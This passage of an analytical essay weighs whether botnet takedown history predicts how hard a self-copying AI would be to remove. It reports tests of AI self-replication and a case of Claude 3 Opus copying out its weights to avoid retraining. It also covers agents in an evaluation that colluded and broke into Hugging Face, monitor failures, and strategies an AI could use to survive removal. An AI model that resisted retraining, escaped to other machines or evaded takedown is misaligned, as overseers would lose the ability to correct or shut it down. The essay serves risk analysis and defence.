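Breaking into such weak targets was usually easier than getting a copy to work. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but rarely got a copy working, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually succeeded at both.

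The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start, which each copy passed to the next. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets had different flaws. At those rates, with one attempt at each step, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps.

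These rates come from tests in which nobody removed copies and the next target was always within reach. In the growth model, d was zero and the researchers supplied K, the pool of machines to infect. Outside the laboratory, K would include only servers with suitable GPUs and a flaw the AI model could exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

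Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers are routine on servers used for AI. Both points can be true, because an office network where the transfer would stand out seldom has the GPUs to run the copy. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, far less than the median of ten days that their paper cites for companies to detect an intruder.

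Researchers announced another prototype in June 2026. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, says it learns as it spreads. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that it moves between devices without human guidance and makes decisions a hacker would normally make, but that experts disagreed about how much alarm it justified.

In RepliBench and the Palisade experiment, researchers told the models what to do. By late 2025, AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously, but other researchers have provoked attempts without a direct order. Air and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%.

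### Servers and money

The tasks in RepliBench include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Computing costs would not be a serious obstacle. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. The $21,000 a month that Emotet's operators reportedly spent on infrastructure would keep 14 to 29 such GPUs running.

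Earning that money is a separate task. Emotet's operators had customers who trusted them, and Qakbot's allegedly negotiated a share of each ransom. RepliBench and the Palisade experiment did not test whether a model could win customers, settle a dispute with a partner or launder a payment. Police have also found and embarrassed human operators through these activities.

People already use AI to set up and manage networks of hacked machines. Google's May report describes APT27, a hacking group linked to China, using the Gemini model to speed up work on a program that was probably for managing relays, which would hide the source of an attack much as a botnet's Tier 1 machines do. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, describes a man who got Google's AI agent to help him by claiming to be an authorised security tester. In August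 2026 Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* described an AI-assisted program for controlling a botnet. In at least the first two cases, a person decided to build the network and used AI to do it.

### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025 Google reported two malware programs that used language models while running. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes this as the first known case of hackers using such malware in a real attack. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary by a member of Google's team, explains that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations. The other program, PROMPTFLUX, which tried to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, was still experimental.

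Google later described HONESTCUE, malware that also queries Gemini for new ways to disguise its code. This resembles the work of TrickBot's "crypter" group, but the adaptation is narrow. A programmer decided in advance that the malware would request a disguise, just as Conficker's programmers decided that it would try new domain names. Gemini's output can vary, but changing how the code looks does not replace a seized server or provide a new way to infect computers.

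Malware that depends on an online model also gives defenders a new way to stop it, by cutting off its access to the model. PROMPTSPY, a program for spying on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and follows the model's instructions about where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The makers had prepared for such a loss by letting operators send the malware new account keys and server addresses. Another program, CLOSEDQUORUM, consults four models before it acts and can continue if one is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*. Malware that ran a copied open-weight model on the infected machine would not have this weakness, but it would need far better hardware than a phone.

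More often, criminals use AI before or during an attack to write ordinary code. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an intruder who logged in with stolen details and ran an AI-written script to map the victim's network. Antivirus programs that look for known files are of little use against a script that is used only once. Google also found two programs used against Ukrainian organisations that contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one of them.

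All this could help operators rebuild faster after a takedown. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker reports that attackers had become more productive at developing malware, but that doesn't show that they return sooner. Showing that would require comparing how long similar groups took to return with and without AI, and none of these reports includes such a comparison. StealC's operators rebuilt within five months in 2026, but the accounts of their return do not mention AI. Lumma's operators had recovered within weeks the year before.

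### Noticing countermeasures and planning over months

When TrickBot's bots received a false file in September 2020, somebody had to recognise it as sabotage. The nearest test of this ability is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack and recover when a step fails. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's Zero Energy simulation, the models also formed and tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier simulations.

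A failed step is easier to deal with than an opponent, though. A broken program usually produces an error, but a sinkhole may be designed to look like a normal server. In Zero Energy, no defender was changing passwords, shutting down machines or feeding the models false information. The results show that the models can work around obstacles, but not whether they would realise that someone was deliberately obstructing them.

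There is even less evidence about long plans. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, while Emotet's operators needed ten months to come back. Even if the operators spent much of that time waiting, an AI in their place would have had to stay hidden, keep access to computing power and remember what it was doing. In 2025, AISI found that models were weak at keeping copies running, and the newer results described here do not cover that ability over weeks or months.

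Google's May report describes a group with suspected links to China that gave its AI agent a memory system to keep track of what it had learned about the targets, a Japanese technology company and a security platform. The agent chose between tools with little human supervision. The group still picked the targets, so the AI remained a tool, but it made some decisions that operators used to make themselves.

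### From tool to operator

Sorting the evidence by who was in charge leaves large gaps.

| Task | People using AI in real operations | AI working without step-by-step human help |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Criminals prepared an attack with an AI-assisted exploit | Simulated networks, and real systems reached during tests |
| Copying itself | No documented case | Tests only, with orders to copy and weak targets |
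| Obtaining servers and money | AI helps build and manage networks of hacked machines | Simplified test tasks |
| Noticing a countermeasure | Malware contains responses that its makers prepared | Recovery from failed steps, with no active defender |
| Rewriting code | AI writes and disguises malware | Models build and repair tools in tests, and experimental malware tries to rewrite itself |
| Planning over months | People make the plans | No test of this length |

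AI systems came closest to acting as the operator in incidents that nobody had ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

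The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, a real target, in pursuit of an aim, so this was more than a person using AI as a tool. There were other such incidents that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. But the agents' developers were already paying for their computing power, so the agents did not have to finance themselves or set up copies elsewhere to keep going.

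The models that have copied themselves are also less capable hackers than the best AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra's weights are on computers that OpenAI controls, so it would have to steal them before it could copy itself elsewhere. The Qwen models can copy themselves freely but have done so only onto easy targets. The gap may not last long, since AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

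None of these tests or incidents involved an AI system restoring itself after a real attempt to remove it. As of May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no case in which anyone had even used a locally run language model to spread copies of itself outside a laboratory. The Palisade researchers ended their longest chain after three copies, although the last copy was still working. Nobody had tried to stop the others.

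## Does the botnet record carry over to AI that copies itself?

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-copying AI from the internet, so we can only predict how that would go from other cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used botnets as his comparison in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", covered by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He called on AI companies to slow down and warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

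The Chinese DoNews column *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is Amodei's 'botnet' really?", 2026) explained the warning with a recent case. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had used the botnets for hundreds of thousands of attacks and rented them to other criminals.

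*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison. Lee pointed out that a botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost, whereas an AI swarm also needs a model and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because the company behind a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for hardware.

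### Two arguments from the same cases

Amodei gave few details and Lee's reply was short, so the two fuller arguments below are reconstructed from the botnet cases and from remarks by people on each side.

A pessimist could argue:

1. Worms faded because they could not adapt to new defences.
2. Some botnets outlived the removal of their copies because their operators could adapt.
3. A goal-directed AI that copied itself would carry the operator inside every copy.
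4. The history of worms therefore understates how hard such an AI would be to remove.

An optimist could answer:

1. For about two decades, skilled people with money and strong motives have stood behind programs that spread.
2. The damage stayed bounded. Victims lost billions of dollars and hospitals had to cancel appointments, but the societies they belonged to recovered.
3. Defenders learned from each return and became better at takedowns.
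4. An intelligence behind a replicator is therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The two conclusions are compatible, because the pessimist's is about how long the AI would last and the optimist's is about how much harm it would do. Both arguments also have weak premises.

### Why worms faded

*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), an essay on the blog Root Cause, gives several reasons internet-wide worms became rare in the 2010s. Operating systems made software flaws harder to exploit, companies installed patches sooner, the computers on the internet became more varied, and defenders organised to detect and sinkhole new outbreaks. A worm with no operator cannot respond to any of these changes, so these reasons support the pessimist.

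Rohlf's other reasons concern the attackers' own choices. A good software flaw became more valuable to spies and criminals, who could use it quietly for months, while a worm would reveal it to everyone within days. Attackers could still write worms, and a few did, but most preferred stealth.

Some worms survived. Conficker still had about half a million infected machines a decade after its release, and Mozi replaces its losses without anyone's help. Survival alone does not seem to require intelligence. The operators of TrickBot and Emotet added the ability to keep using their bots, and to get new ones, while defenders were trying to stop them.

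An AI trying to avoid removal might decide to stay quiet, as the human attackers did. It would then be harder to find, but it would also be less dangerous while it stayed quiet, because it would have to limit how many machines it took over and what it did with them.

### Operators outside the network, an AI inside it

Emotet is the best evidence for the pessimistic view that botnet operators can defeat a takedown by adapting. Police removed or cut off nearly every copy, but the operators rebuilt it using another group's bots. GameOver Zeus and Rustock never recovered, even though the people behind them apparently remained free, so the pessimistic view holds for some botnets but not all.

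Whenever a botnet recovered, the people who organised the recovery were beyond the takedown's reach. Emotet's main operator seems to have started working for Conti within weeks. An AI that ran only on infected machines would have nowhere else to survive, so deleting every copy would end it.

The pessimist can reply that finding every copy is very hard, and that one survivor would be enough to start again. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. On average, ten copies would survive, each as capable as the original.

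Assuming independence probably overstates the AI's chance of survival, though, because the copies would share the same model and many of the same habits. A trace that revealed one copy would probably reveal the rest. If defenders have a 30% chance of finding a trace common to all the copies, the AI's chance of survival is at most 70%, however many copies it has made. Sality's bots, for example, all used the same protocol, so one method cut off tens of thousands of them. An AI could vary the software around its model more easily than a botnet's operator could patch old bots, but altering the model itself would take computing power and might make it less capable.

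If the copies made the decisions themselves, that would also change which takedown methods worked. Nobody has tried any of these methods on a self-copying AI in the wild, so the right-hand column of this table is inference.

| Action | Effect on a botnet run by people | Probable effect on an AI that runs in every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers | Bots receive no orders | Little, unless the copies depend on one server |
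| Sinkhole or false lists of neighbours | Bots lose contact and get no new orders | Copies lose contact but can go on acting alone |
| Forced uninstall | Removes bots, but operators can infect new machines | Ends the AI if it reaches every copy |
| Arrest | Removes workers and their knowledge | Affects only people who help the AI |
| Seizing money | Takes savings that could pay for a return | Matters if the AI rents its hardware, less if it steals it |
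| Cutting off a model provider | Usually none | Stops every copy that relies on that provider |

The biggest loss for defenders facing self-copying AI is the ability to disable it by isolation. They disabled Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and Sality by cutting the bots off from their operators, without having to clean most of the infected computers. This worked because the bots needed orders to act, but an AI that was cut off could make its own decisions.

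Besides infecting machines, an AI could rent a server under a false name or leave a copy of itself in online storage, although a stored copy does nothing until a person or another program starts it. If the AI were based on an open-weight model, anyone could download that model again after a takedown. Only the AI's own copies would contain its instructions, its memory and any extra training.

### Agents made of text files

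Those instructions may be enough to spread some agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each agent is defined by a small set of text files and uses a language model running elsewhere. Today's leading models would struggle to steal their own weights and run them on other computers, but such an agent could reproduce by copying a few files.

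A human-run botnet has already come close to being able to rebuild itself. Trend Micro analysed what appears to be the small botnet that a man ran with the help of Google's AI agent. The server's code and everything needed to operate it fitted into three text files, about four printed pages in all. A new AI session could use these files to restore the whole operation on another server, though a person still had to start the session. When TrickBot lost its servers, it needed staff who knew the system to replace them, whereas here most of that knowledge was written down.

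Agents made of text files resemble a botnet in that their intelligence is outside the copies. But a botnet's operators want it to survive, while the company that supplies an agent's model can be expected to shut the agent down once it notices what is happening. The agent could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. Open-weight models are currently weaker at long tasks, so a few companies are well placed to intervene, though they will become less so as open models improve.

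*Personality Self-Replicators* also raises the possibility that self-copying agents could evolve. If copies differ slightly, those better at hiding from providers will leave more descendants, even if none of them plans it. But most mutations are harmful and many lineages die out, so variation alone does not guarantee a successful replicator. The post predicts that the agents would be about as harmful and as hard to shut down as computer viruses, but it does not present them as a likely threat to humanity's existence.

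### Small programs and large models

Many security specialists doubt that a powerful AI could spread like malware, because a model that large would be conspicuous to transfer and little hardware could run it. One specialist told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

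Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tried to answer this objection in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They studied small models on cheap household devices, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process. The tests were simplified, and the researchers had removed some security measures, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

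Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate. In a Reuters report that Geo News republished as *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because a worm that could improvise ways into devices and needed no central service might be hard to contain.

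Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days. Under the growth model described earlier, if the number doubled every three days and nobody interfered, an AI starting on one device would need about 65 days to reach three million, the combined size of the four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026. Defenders would have far more time to respond than they had against the worms of the early internet, which could reach a large share of all connected computers within hours.

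Doubling every three days corresponds to an infection rate, b, of about 0.23 a day. Mozi infections on similar devices last two days on average, which corresponds to a removal rate, d, of about 0.5 a day. An AI with these two rates would die out. To spread, it would have to stay on each device longer than Mozi does or copy itself faster. Nobody has measured either rate for a self-copying AI outside a test network.

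Small models are also much weaker than the models that compromised AISI's hardest simulated network. An AI could try to get around this by splitting a large model across many small devices. Suppose the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and each TV box can hold 4 gigabytes. The AI would need a chain of 250 boxes, and data would have to pass through all of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If each step takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 12.5 seconds and a 25-token sentence takes more than five minutes. The chain could work on many sentences at once, but it would be slow to react, and it would break if one owner unplugged a box, unless the AI kept spares.

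The size objection therefore applies strongly to the most capable models and less to small ones. Zhou and Freeman's scenario becomes much more serious if a small model can move from household devices to the processors in data centres. They raise that possibility in their post, but the tests described here do not demonstrate it.

### Whether rogue AIs could be shut out of computing power

An AI with money could rent or buy hardware instead of stealing it. People who work on AI safety disagree about how easily governments could prevent this. Those who think it would be difficult point out that graphics chips, including ordinary gaming cards, are spread around the world and that nobody tracks most of them. Some companies rent out powerful servers with hardly any identity checks. An AI could also recruit people to buy chips in shops or set up fake companies. It could split into dozens or hundreds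 of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the others. Hacker networks and insurgencies have been hard to eliminate for similar reasons.

Their opponents reply that the more work the AIs do, the easier they are to detect. Police may struggle to prevent the crimes that bring in the money, but stopping the AIs from spending it on computing power should be easier. Governments that could agree to slow AI development could probably also agree to restrict the sale and rental of chips.

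The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who expect rogue AIs to be hard to shut down accept that the world could keep the AIs from getting most graphics chips, probably leaving them with less than 5%. They also accept that surviving takes much less skill than taking over. They claim only that getting rid of the AIs completely might be difficult.

The botnet cases partly support both sides. StealC's operators rebuilt their network with a hosting company known for sheltering criminals, but investigators found the new servers and took them down. Renting a data centre full of graphics chips costs more than renting a command server and should be easier to notice.

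Governments might eventually control the chips themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. All countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate, and the measure would not affect TV boxes or chips already sold without the feature.

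### Threats that work on people

Police limited botnets partly by arresting operators, naming them and making their customers nervous. Rohlf doubts that arrest would deter an AI agent and writes that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". He concludes that a society that relies too heavily on deterrence will never fully solve cybercrime.

The difference between people and software may be smaller in practice than this suggests, because the threat of arrest did little to deter the most important operators either. The alleged leaders of TrickBot and Qakbot kept working for years in Russia, where foreign police could not reach them. An AI would be more like them than like the programmers whom police caught in Miami and South Korea.

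Software might also respond to other threats, such as deletion. An AI with a long-term aim has a reason to avoid being deleted, so in principle people could bargain with it. But a government would have to promise credibly to leave the AI alone if it behaved, and it is hard to imagine a government promising that to a program running on hijacked computers.

Sowing distrust is more promising. Lumma's customers left when they could no longer tell who was running the service, and an AI that dealt with strangers could face the same problem. Its copies might trust one another more than criminals do, since they would share aims. But if the AI were based on an open-weight model, defenders could run that model too and pass their version off as one of the copies, as researchers did with fake Emotet bots.

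Rohlf also considers how an AI might earn money legally, through freelance writing, programming or rewards for reporting software flaws. Payments too small for a person to live on might be enough for a program that works all day and has few expenses. If the customers were satisfied, nobody would have a reason to call the police. Botnet takedowns offer little guidance for this case because investigators could start from the victims.

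### What an AI would want from its victims

The optimist is right that the damage was limited, but the profit motive may be a large part of the reason. Criminals kept infected computers working because they earned money from them. An AI with a different aim might have no reason to keep them working. In that case, the harm from TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot reflects what their operators chose to do rather than the most they could have done.

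An AI running on other people's machines would have a reason to avoid damaging the ones it needs, but only for as long as it needs them. Optimists can argue that it would depend on those machines even more than a criminal does, because destroying its power supply or networks would destroy it too. But it could still wreck a hospital's records without losing any copies of itself.

It is also unclear whether an AI would develop aims of its own. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that sceptics think the "rogue" agents of summer 2026 were pursuing goals people had set. The computer scientist Vishal Misra said the agents had done what they were trained to do, and he blamed lax security in the testing environment. This is reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about their behaviour, because they pursued an ordinary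 goal by breaking into Hugging Face, which nobody had wanted them to do. An agent pursuing a high score may have no reason to consider the victim, unlike a criminal seeking ransoms, who has to consider whether the victim will pay.

People can also give AI destructive aims. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents built for military hacking are a catastrophic risk, and that most accounts of AI escaping human control are vague by comparison. If the paper is right, the closest precedent is NotPetya, which military hackers created.

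NotPetya is the best available test of what happens without the profit motive, and it caused more than $10 billion in damage. Amodei warned of hundreds of billions. For another sense of scale, Ortutay cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Both events did enormous damage quickly, and people recovered from both. But nobody was trying to prevent recovery from the faulty update, and NotPetya could not rewrite itself when companies began to restore their systems. An AI might both resist recovery and rewrite itself, so neither event sets an upper limit on the damage it could do.

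### Speed, numbers and defenders with AI

The optimist's argument that skilled and well-funded people have already had their chance holds within a narrow range. Conti had only 87 salaried employees at one point. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 AI agents, which did not need to recruit or train anybody. Governments have employed larger and more skilled groups of hackers than Conti, but they had political reasons to hold back.

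More agents do not automatically produce better results, but Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of them making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a worldwide effect. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought a takeover of the entire internet was nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. These views are compatible, since an attacker can do great damage without controlling the whole internet.

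Defenders will also have AI, and Rohlf expected it to help them a great deal and attackers only slightly, since models that can find flaws can also patch them before anyone exploits them. In 2024 he judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model could exploit systems in real time. Models have since done so in tests, so that part of his case is out of date. His point about patching still holds, but patching helps least with the devices that Zhou and Freeman studied, because the owner of an off-brand TV box may never receive an update, however quickly somebody finds the flaw.

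AI companies are also building ways to stop their own agents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a monitor that checks its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to problems. Staff must then pause the agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Axios, OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. These systems monitor agents that still run on the company's computers, where stopping them is comparatively easy, and would be of no direct use against copies already running elsewhere.

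There is good evidence that botnet defenders learn, but their learning took more than 15 years and often came from failures. Operation Endgame has repeatedly targeted the same kinds of malware, partly because earlier takedowns disrupted them too briefly. Defenders have so far only rehearsed against a self-copying AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research institute, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Whether defenders could withstand several failures would depend on what the AI did in the meantime.

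### Containing an AI and eradicating it

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also from RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do if those early chances had passed. He assumes that an AI has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone.

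One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people would need for their response, and other countries might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

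Another way to stop an AI that copies itself is to shut down the internet. The most practical method may be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which help computers find the address that belongs to a name. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the information for a day or so, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Malware that carries a list of such addresses can defeat a domain-name sinkhole in the same way.

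Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet. Police could leave GameOver Zeus's isolated bots for later, but isolated copies of an AI might keep doing harm.

Vermeer sees more promise in using other AI systems against a rogue AI, though he calls the idea speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue copies and delete them. Strict limits on the hunter might make it lose, but if it had enough freedom to win, it might escape control itself. It would have a large advantage, though, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

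He concludes that none of these tools is reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning before a crisis. He assumes such a crisis from the start, so his paper is not evidence that one is likely. He also leaves out more local measures, such as separating networks or cutting the power to a data centre. These are much closer to what police do to botnets, and they would be most useful while the AI was still in a few places.

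### Estimating persistence and catastrophe separately

In the Reuters report that Geo News republished, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that nobody yet knows how likely it is that AI models will spread by themselves, only that the chance is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Botnets can help with one part of the estimate. Let R be the event that a self-copying AI is still active two years after a serious attempt to remove it, and C the event that it causes a catastrophe. Then

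P(C) = P(R) × P(C given R) + P(not R) × P(C given not R)

Suppose two people, Nadia and Tom, both put P(R) at 20% based on the history of worms. They then read about Emotet and the other botnets, and agree that this evidence is three times as likely if R is true as if it is false. They keep the ratio that low because Emotet's operators were outside its network, and because botnets that return get more attention than those that stay down. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so P(R) becomes 3/7, or about 43%.

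Nadia and Tom disagree about what a persistent AI would do. Nadia thinks it would be a costly nuisance, like a botnet, and puts P(C given R) at 0.1%. Tom thinks it would gather resources until it could do something much worse, and puts it at 20%. For simplicity, both ignore the last term of the equation.

| | Before the botnet evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI persists | 20% | 43% |
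| Nadia's chance of catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Tom's chance of catastrophe | 4% | 8.6% |

All these figures are invented. The evidence has roughly doubled both estimates of catastrophe, but Tom's is still 200 times as high as Nadia's.

Nadia might say that the record of botnets should also lower Tom's 20% estimate. Suppose she listed 100 botnets that had survived takedowns and none had caused a catastrophe. The true rate for such botnets would probably be below about 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce no catastrophes in 100 cases only about 5% of the time. Tom would then have to explain why an AI is different. He could say that the botnets' operators wanted money and had a few dozen employees, while an AI might have another aim and thousands of copies. How far he should lower his estimate depends on how good that explanation is, and counting more criminal botnets would not settle that.

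The term they ignored also matters. NotPetya did its damage without anyone having to keep it running, and an AI could likewise cause a catastrophe before defenders removed it. Even a very low estimate of persistence would not rule that out.
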